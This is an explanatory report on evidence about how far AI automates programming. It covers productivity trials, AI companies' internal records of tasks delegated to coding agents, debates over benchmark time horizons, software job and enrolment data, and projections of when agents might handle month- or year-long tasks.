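People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests by one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the total time the eight were estimated to take without AI. Even a large time saving has little value if nobody needed the tool being built.

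METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 20 hours, so the gain is 2.5-fold. But if the person's original workload was four hours of coding and four of meetings, AI would cut it from eight hours to five, a 1.6-fold gain. The larger figure assumes that all the extra coding is as valuable as the rest. A randomized trial with tasks chosen in advance comes closer to measuring the smaller figure.

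The person who saved the most time ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials may therefore understate how much AI can help people who work on several tasks in parallel.

Anthropic had earlier used a similar method on 100,000 conversations. Claude's estimates gave an average time saving of 80%, or a fivefold speedup.

### Larger experiments inside companies

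Earlier trials mostly found clear gains, but they used older tools and often artificial tasks. In a 2023 trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Becker and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably included many similar programs. In 2024, Google gave 96 of its engineers a more complex task and found that AI sped up the work by 21%, according to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*.

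*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of trials, which covered ordinary work by 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Each company gave a random group of developers a tool that suggests code completions. Developers using the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%.

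If the developers worked the same hours, completing 26% more tasks means spending about 21% less time on each. This doesn't contradict METR's result. Less experienced developers gained most from the completion tools, while METR recruited experts working on their own projects. Cui and colleagues also counted pull requests, which AI can increase if people divide their work into smaller pieces, whereas METR's developers defined their tasks before knowing whether they could use AI. The completion tools were much weaker than today's agents, so we can infer little about current AI from the 26% increase.

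*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examined Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, newer tools that Microsoft engineers began using widely in January 2026. This non-randomized study used the output of engineers who never used either agent to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without one. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months.

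Engineers at Microsoft already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% gain came on top of any gain from those tools. When Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the analysis as if the agents had arrived three months earlier, they found no effect, as a sound method should. But the adopters chose to use the agents, and something else, such as a project that got busy in January, could have raised their output. The three researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

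More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, and faster coding helps less when people still have to do the steps that follow it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 companies as they adopted AI and found that agents made coding more productive but also lengthened code reviews and led to more requests for changes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a moderate rise in new apps on four large marketplaces but no rise in total app use.

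These results are hard to combine because researchers measure different things. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes across the literature, and a typical study used five of them.

### The newest trials

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, so that participants can't withhold tasks where AI helps most. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that further trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone worked with AI, this measures the gain from using a better model rather than the gain from using AI at all.

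Two other trials found that using AI can leave programmers with a weaker understanding of their code, an effect that timing a single task can miss. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Both ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but understood their code much less. When they had to extend it without the agent, most of their advantage disappeared. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a trial with 52 developers, AI also lowered comprehension, except among people who used it for explanations instead of delegating the work. Programmers who have to change their code later may therefore lose some of the time they saved.

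AI still doesn't always save time, even at first. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a very small comparison of robotics developers, those with an agent took at least as long as those without on every task on the first day, and finished only 3 of 12 attempts within the time limit.

None of these trials compares professionals' ordinary work using the strongest current models with their ordinary work using no AI. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a registered one-day experiment at a company's sites in India that should fill part of this gap. The researchers plan to test whether access to AI improves people's work on set tasks, and whether it helps less when the requirements come as an interview transcript. The same models will also attempt every task alone, which should show how much the people add.

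## How agents do on tasks delegated inside AI companies

AI companies keep records of what happens when their researchers delegate work to agents. Much of this work is programming, such as writing experiment code or finding out why a training run crashed. OpenAI analysed such records in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and in a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

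### Why delegated tasks are a different test

Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can grade and try to write complete instructions, but a researcher who delegates a task usually does neither. The request may be vague, the code may depend on the company's internal systems, and the researcher has to be able to use the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the need for mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks and away from the messiness of real work.

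People choose what to delegate, so the tasks in the records aren't a random sample of a researcher's work, and the mix changes over time. The tasks also have no prepared tests for grading the results.

OpenAI instead used an *agentic classifier*, an AI agent that judges whether each task succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and the September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Leaving them out could change the success rate a good deal. For example, if 20 of 100 tasks had unclear outcomes and half of the other 80 succeeded, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

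The time estimates may also be too high. When METR had GPT-5 estimate from its staff's transcripts how long tasks would take a human, the estimates were mostly higher than people's. The same error in OpenAI's data would make the tasks look longer, and the agents more capable, than they are.

### OpenAI's figures

In September, OpenAI reported that agents' success rates had generally risen between January and July at several task lengths. But a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a human four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described these as tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

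The November report counts only tasks that agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI updated its method for this comparison, so the figures in the two reports aren't exactly comparable. If they were, and more than half of the successes in March had needed help, agents would have completed over 26% of the longer tasks that month, counting those done with help. That is more than twice the unassisted rate.

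In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time.

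Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. Inference code is a specialised area where speed matters a great deal, so Udinmwen (2026) generalises too far in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by presenting the second figure as a weakness in core software engineering. If monitoring tasks tend to be shorter, that may also explain part of the gap.

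Researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI warns that such increases can also reflect a switch to more expensive models. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

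In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. This shows how much researchers value agents, but not how much time agents save them. In interviews, OpenAI staff complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgement.

### What people choose to delegate

As agents improve, people give them harder work, which holds down the measured success rate. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold during the first half of 2026.

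Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a researcher may also delegate harder three-hour tasks than before. Suppose agents succeed on 50% of routine three-hour tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and 80% of the delegated tasks are routine. The overall success rate is 42%. Later, agents succeed on 80% of the routine tasks and 30% of the difficult ones, but only 40% of the delegated tasks are routine. The overall rate rises by eight percentage points, to 50%, although agents have improved by 30 points on routine tasks and 20 on difficult ones.

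The overall success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agents, as researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of that work. OpenAI's September data showed notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs, where success rates are high. If monitoring and inference code were the only kinds of work, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25% respectively, raising monitoring's share of tasks from zero to 39% would lift the overall rate from 25% to 46%.

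OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents. To find out which effect was larger, OpenAI would have to rerun a fixed sample of old requests with newer models.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam used these records to challenge METR's time horizons and the forecasts that depend on them. He compares 80% horizons, and calculates his ratio roughly as follows:

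1. Take a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.
2. Convert the score into an 80% time horizon, using the relationship between ECI scores and METR's horizons.
3. Estimate an 80% horizon from the tasks that people delegated inside the company.
4. Divide the benchmark-based horizon by the internal one.

Naam found that the benchmark estimates for the models the companies were using were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He based Google's internal horizon on its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. His benchmark-based estimate for the best models as of 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

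Dividing 26.7 hours by those two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If Naam used the same internal horizons throughout, the matched benchmark estimates must be a little over six hours for both companies.

As a rough check, METR's S-shaped curve can be drawn through OpenAI's two published October success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. This gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure, and a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours.

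The 80% result is sensitive to small changes in the data, however, because 16 minutes is far below the length of the shortest tasks in that calculation. If agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if they had completed 37%, it would be under 10 minutes.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Applying the same curve to the March figures gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes and a 50% horizon of 51 minutes. From March to October, the 80% horizon hardly changed, which fits Naam's argument, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's newest tasks, but still fast. Naam's conclusion that growth is slow therefore depends heavily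 on using the 80% horizon.

### Three objections, and two other explanations

Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that ECI may not be the best measure to convert into time horizons. This matters most for the 26.7-hour estimate, which extrapolates well beyond the longest 80% horizon on METR's 1.1 chart, Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes. Replacing the estimate with that measured horizon reduces the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to about 15. This comparison is biased toward a smaller gap, because Mythos Preview is an older model from another company, but even a ratio of 15 is large.

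Naam also considers whether Anthropic might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Better agents at Anthropic could explain some of the difference between the ratios of 133 and 33, since the 133 compares OpenAI's work with the best models from any company, but not the 33 itself, which compares OpenAI's models with themselves.

Anthropic has not published comparable success rates, and Naam criticises it for this. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The figure is a share of the work, so it can't be converted into a success rate or a time horizon.

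The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible, for instance when a researcher asks for an improvement that doesn't exist. These tasks especially lower an 80% horizon, because if a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

If 10% of tasks were impossible, OpenAI's October rates imply that agents completed 51% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 39% of the possible four-to-eight-hour ones. The 80% horizon on possible tasks would then be about 26 minutes instead of 16. If 20% were impossible, the horizon would be about 44 minutes, which would reduce Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

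Familiarity with the code could also explain much of the rest. METR's human times mostly come from people new to the code, who took about five to 18 times as long as maintainers in a small comparison, while OpenAI's researchers delegate work on systems they know. If OpenAI's estimates are closer to the time someone familiar with the code would need, many of its three-hour tasks would be rated much longer on METR's scale.

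The standard for success also differs. METR's benchmark counts code that passes automatic tests, but a delegated task may also fail because the researcher can't use the result. When maintainers judged the code instead of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter and GPT-5's was about 20 times shorter, though OpenAI's classifier may be more lenient than those maintainers.

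A gap of 33 is therefore not very surprising and doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. Naam makes a stronger point when he criticizes people who treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job they can give an agent at work. As he acknowledges, METR has been trying to narrow the gap with better benchmarks, most recently in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

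Two weeks before OpenAI's November report, METR published evidence suggesting much faster progress. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier pace.

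The measure is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index that Naam used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

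METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had no control group and only limited access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

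Readers can't check much of the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. So even publishing all of it might not have settled the question.

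In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must speed up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and read only its public version.

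Her argument starts from the two sources of progress, which are more computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to make up for the part that stays the same. Let s be the share of earlier progress that came from better methods, and x the factor by which these now improve faster:

overall pace = (1 − s) + s·x

An overall pace of 2 requires x to be 3 if methods accounted for half of earlier progress, and 2.5 if they accounted for two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

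Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In one researcher's simple model, progress on methods grows with the square root of each. Making progress two to three times faster without more computing power would therefore require labour to speed up about four to nine times. She raises her estimate to around ten times because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times in their own work.

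A tenfold speed-up of everything researchers do is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's records. To cut the time researchers spend on each job by nine-tenths, agents would have to do nearly all the work, including the planning and checking. OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, and very little of what they produce is high-level planning.

Anthropic's agents may be better or have easier work, but Cotra's result is also very sensitive to the starting figure. If the overall pace is 1.4 times the old one, as in METR's analysis of all developers, the same two steps give a labour speed-up of about three, which is more plausible. Self-reports are weak evidence for the higher figure, because the developers in METR's first trial badly misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

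### How fast progress fits with modest success

Going from 23% to 46% in seven months is fast progress, even though 46% is a modest success rate. Similarly, METR's finding is about how quickly a score is rising and doesn't show how often an agent can finish a researcher's task without help.

A modest success rate can also save a lot of time if failed attempts waste little of it. Suppose a researcher delegates ten tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and spends 20 minutes on each to explain it and check the result. At a 46% success rate, the agents save 13.8 hours of work and the researcher spends 3.3 hours explaining and checking, a net saving of 10.5 hours out of 30. At March's rate of 23%, the net saving would have been only 3.6 hours. Doubling the success rate nearly triples the net saving because the time spent explaining and checking stays the same.

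If explaining and checking took an hour per task, the researcher would lose about three hours at a 23% success rate and save almost four at 46%. So agents can go from wasting time to saving it without becoming reliable enough to work unsupervised. The complaints about slop matter partly because bad work that looks good takes longer to check.

Lorica notes that METR's evidence may not apply to more complex work, because much of it comes from tasks with clear answers. Developing AI involves many such tasks, such as checking whether a training run is healthy, and agents can speed these up while people still decide which ideas to pursue. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company's computing power had also grown.

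Speeding up individual steps may still have little effect on the whole process. OpenAI expects that the tasks agents can't do will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottleneck, so overall progress probably won't keep up with its measures of coding and experiments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly reports that some parts of AI research at Google are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

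## Software jobs and hiring since 2023

If agents do a growing share of programming, employers may need fewer programmers. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology argues that layoffs, though the most obvious sign of this, are the wrong one to watch. Firing people is expensive, and the company loses the knowledge it needs to use AI well. A company can instead reduce its number of programmers within a few years by not replacing those who leave. Automation would therefore probably show up first as slower hiring, especially of people starting their careers.

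If AI is automating programming, the number of programmers should fall relative to other staff in the same industry, and the gap should widen as models improve. AI agents reached a one-hour time horizon only in early 2025, so agents that capable can't have caused job losses in 2023, though employers may have used simpler AI tools or held back hiring because they expected better ones.

### Young workers in the payroll records

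The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, including at least 250,000 aged 22–25. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compares how employment has changed for different age groups since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Young workers in less exposed occupations show how young people were doing in general, and older workers in the more exposed occupations show how those occupations were doing.

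Software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI. By September 2025, the number of developers aged 22–25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment in the older age groups kept growing. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for the rest.

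Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended the study to June 2026. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

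Nearly all of the decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs came from reduced hiring, since those already in these jobs became less likely to leave. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to work alongside it. Both findings are consistent with AI automating some of the work.

But the 19% figure covers more than programming. Leaving out all computer occupations only narrows the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Something is also holding back young customer service workers and receptionists, so better coding agents can't be the whole explanation.

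### What else could explain the decline?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival causes by adding controls for other features of each occupation. These estimates come from a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018:

| Controls | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed jobs minus least exposed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | 4 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | 4 |
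| Remote work | −15 points | 5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | 5 |
| All three | −8 points | 6 |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Controlling for sensitivity to rates doesn't change the result, but the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and started to fall, which is stronger evidence against rates as the cause.

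Companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and may simply have been correcting for it. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points, to about 17 below its level before the pandemic, so reversing the boom accounts for only 13 points of the fall. The correction could explain more of the 20% fall for software developers, because that fall is measured from a peak.

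A change in US tax law is another possible explanation. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for software development costs over several years, until Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025. Companies might also have moved young workers' jobs abroad, especially after getting used to remote work. But the same pattern appears outside technology firms and in jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller.

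These checks are less useful for programming than they seem. If bank teller jobs also declined, the change in software tax rules can't explain the whole pattern, but it may still have reduced the number of developer jobs. Offshoring may also have reduced it without explaining the whole pattern, since programming is easy to do remotely.

Controlling for education cuts the estimate in half, the only large change from any control, but the result is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, which would have nothing to do with AI. But AI may be best at replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect.

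The size of the decline also depends on the data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. For professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses another official survey with data up to September 2026, also finds a relative decline of about 12% for young workers in exposed jobs, but their actual number has hardly fallen.

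Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. With the broadest set of controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier declines mostly to factors other than AI, which is consistent with how little agents could do in 2023.

### Are there fewer programmers overall?

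Using official surveys, Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, counts a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT came out. But growth in programming jobs more broadly has slowed sharply. Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, studied all occupations in which programming is an important skill, which make up about 3.7% of US employment. Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards.

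The two economists, who work at the Federal Reserve, wanted to know whether the industries that employ coders had just slowed down. They calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained a fixed share of the staff in every industry. If banks employed 5% more people, for example, they would also employ 5% more coders. Since ChatGPT's release, actual coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than this baseline. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 9% fewer coders than expected.

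This is better evidence about programming than the payroll study's 19%, because it covers only coders and rules out a general slump in the technology industry. But it can't separate the effect of AI from other things that affect coders in particular, such as the tax change, offshoring or a correction after companies hired too many.

Job titles may explain part of the gap between Bessen's figure of more than 5% annual growth and Crane and Soto's 1%. Use of the title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades, so some of the new developers may be doing work once done under that title. ADP Research, however, found from payroll data that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier.

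### Job advertisements in 2026

Demand for developers recovered as agents became much more capable. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that US software postings rose almost 15% between Claude Code's launch in February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings overall fell 7%. Fortune reported in August that developer postings in Britain rose 14% while total vacancies fell about 10%.

Software job postings fell a long way before they began to recover. On 1 May 2026, they were 28% below their February 2020 level, according to FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. The recovery may have paused. In *State of the tech job market*, Rachitsky (2026) found in November that demand for engineers at technology companies had stalled.

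Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in US software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. This is weak evidence of a shift away from junior staff, because senior roles made up a similar share of all software postings in early 2026 (69%, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, compared with about 14% of postings in all occupations). Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37% of the increase, and some of these may also be senior roles.

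Suppose there were 100 software postings in May 2025 and 114 a year later. Senior roles would account for 79 of the 114 and 10 of the 14 added, so 69 of the original 100 would have been senior, the same 69% share as a year later. If Indeed defined "senior" the same way in both analyses, junior and mid-level postings together grew nearly as fast as senior ones. Entry-level postings could still have fallen if mid-level ones made up for it, but the published figures don't separate the two.

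The recovery therefore didn't shift the market much toward senior jobs, but it didn't restore beginners' earlier opportunities either. Entry-level jobs can become very scarce. In South Korea's IT sector, postings fell 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level jobs, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026).

Job postings are also a weaker measure than employment, because an employer can advertise a job and never fill it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that AI encourages this by making advertisements easier to produce.

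### Fewer computer science students

Fewer students are choosing computing in response to this market. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science in autumn 2026 fell 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, and health programmes at four-year colleges grew 6.2%. The final figures are due in January.

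The fall in computer science enrolment mainly reflects what students expect of the job market. Students who start a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, so they have to guess what the market will be like then. They also hear how hard it is for graduates to find work now, whatever the cause. Enrolment fell for years after the dot-com crash of 2000, long before AI could write useful code. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, but also affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

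Smaller classes will produce fewer computing graduates around 2030, so the number of developers aged 22–25 could fall even if employers want just as many. This will make the employment data harder to interpret.

### What "AI writes a quarter of our code" means

People discussing software jobs often cite company statements about how much code AI writes. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI had written perhaps 20–30% of the code in the company's repositories. Both figures date from before coding agents were common, and the shares are probably much higher now.

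These percentages depend heavily on what a company counts. In June 2024, four months before Pichai's statement, Google researchers reported a share of 50%. They divided the number of characters in accepted AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones engineers typed by hand, leaving out pasted text. Neither figure is wrong, and Pichai's lower one doesn't reflect a decline in Google's AI.

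Such figures show how widely engineers use AI and how much of its output they accept, but not how much work it saves. Coding is a small part of most developers' week, and engineers still have to explain each task and check the result.

AI's share of a company's code rises when AI writes longer code than people do. Suppose a team gives half its features to AI and writes the other half by hand. If a feature takes a person 100 lines and the AI 200, the company can say that AI writes two thirds of its code, although AI built only half the features. A better measure of automation would be how many hours of people's time each finished feature takes.

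### Why cheaper software could mean more programmers

AI can reduce the hours each feature takes without reducing the number of jobs. If AI doubles what each developer produces, a company can make the same software with half the staff, or the price can fall and customers can buy more. Employment stays the same if customers buy twice as much software, and rises if they buy more.

Economists describe this with the *price elasticity of demand*, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If productivity is multiplied by A, the price falls in proportion and ε stays constant, then:

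new employment = old employment × A^(ε − 1)

If developers' productivity doubles and the price of software halves, their employment rises by 41% when the price elasticity of demand for software is 1.5 and falls by 29% when it is 0.5. In practice the price would fall by less than half, because developers' pay is only part of the cost of software.

Bessen argues that demand for software has been elastic for decades. Developers more than doubled their output per person between 2003 and 2025, yet their number grew because total output rose even faster. He estimates that productivity growth increased from 3.9% a year before 2022 to 6.0% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of developers kept rising. He says that three years of data are only suggestive, and the estimates also depend on statisticians' judgments of how much better and cheaper software has become.

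If demand for software is elastic enough, AI can take over a large part of programming while the number of programmers grows. Record employment is therefore not evidence that AI has automated little of the work.

To show that cheaper software is creating jobs, researchers would need evidence that prices are falling, customers are using more software as a result, and employment is growing where developers use AI most. So far the evidence is mixed. The rise in developer postings since early 2025 is consistent with this explanation, although the restored tax deduction may have contributed. But the study of app marketplaces by Demirer and colleagues found more new apps without the increase in total use that strong demand for extra software would produce.

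Crane and Soto expect demand to respond more in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Demand can also reach a limit. In textiles, cheaper cloth created jobs for over a century, until people had about as many clothes as they wanted. Further automation then reduced employment. Bessen thinks the same could happen to software. He also thinks jobs could disappear even while demand grows, if AI learned to produce software without any human labour. He doesn't expect this soon, because people still have to design new products and check that the software does what they intended.

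## The case for and against reading the gains as automation

"The automation of programming" can mean that AI does many programming tasks alone, that it does most of a programmer's job, or that it replaces programmers. People often use evidence for one of these to argue for another.

To show that AI can do many tasks alone, researchers need to measure how often it succeeds without human help on a fair sample of tasks, as judged by someone who has to use the result. They now have a good deal of such evidence for tasks of a few hours. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

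To show that AI can do most of a programmer's job, researchers would need to record how programmers spend all their working time, including meetings, design, reviews and maintenance, and how many of those hours people no longer have to work. An agent could complete every coding task it receives and still leave people to discuss and decide what to build.

To show that AI can replace programmers, we would need to see organisations deliver and maintain the same software for years with far fewer programmers. Employment figures can't settle this, because cheaper software may increase the demand for it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, uses a thought experiment instead. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers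 than stop using for coding.

This test is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a company produces 100 units of software with engineers and agents together, 60 with agents alone and 50 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the agents, so the agents pass the test. But firing the engineers would cut its output by 40%, so it would have good reason to keep them.

### From a working week to a working year

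The simplest argument for coming automation extends METR's trend:

1. The best models can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, as Faisal reports. This is taken here as their 50% horizon in November 2026.
2. The horizon doubles every d months.
3. Reaching tasks of L hours takes log₂(L/40) doublings, or d × log₂(L/40) months.
4. Once the horizon is longer than any piece of work programmers do, AI can do their work.

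The length of task that AI can complete would have to double 2.1 more times to reach a working month of 170 hours, and 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table below uses November's doubling time of 3.6 months and the doubling time since 2019 of about 6.4 months (196 days).

The calculation for 80% success also needs a current 80% horizon. tdo gave GPT-5's two horizons as 137 and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. The same ratio today would put the 80% horizon at about seven hours. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was measured at about three hours in April. Extending that to November gives a similar result, with 12 hours at the fast pace and between six and seven at the slow one.

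| Task length | 50% success, fast pace | 50% success, slow pace | 80% success, fast pace | 80% success, slow pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week | November 2026 | November 2026 | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working month | July 2027 | January 2028 | March 2028 | April 2029 |
| Working year | July 2028 | November 2029 | April 2029 | March 2031 |

Errors in the starting point have a fairly small effect on the projected dates. ErnestScribbler found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which would move every date by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. Even dividing the horizons by 33, the gap Naam found between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work, would delay the dates by only 18 months at the fast pace, provided the gap stayed constant.

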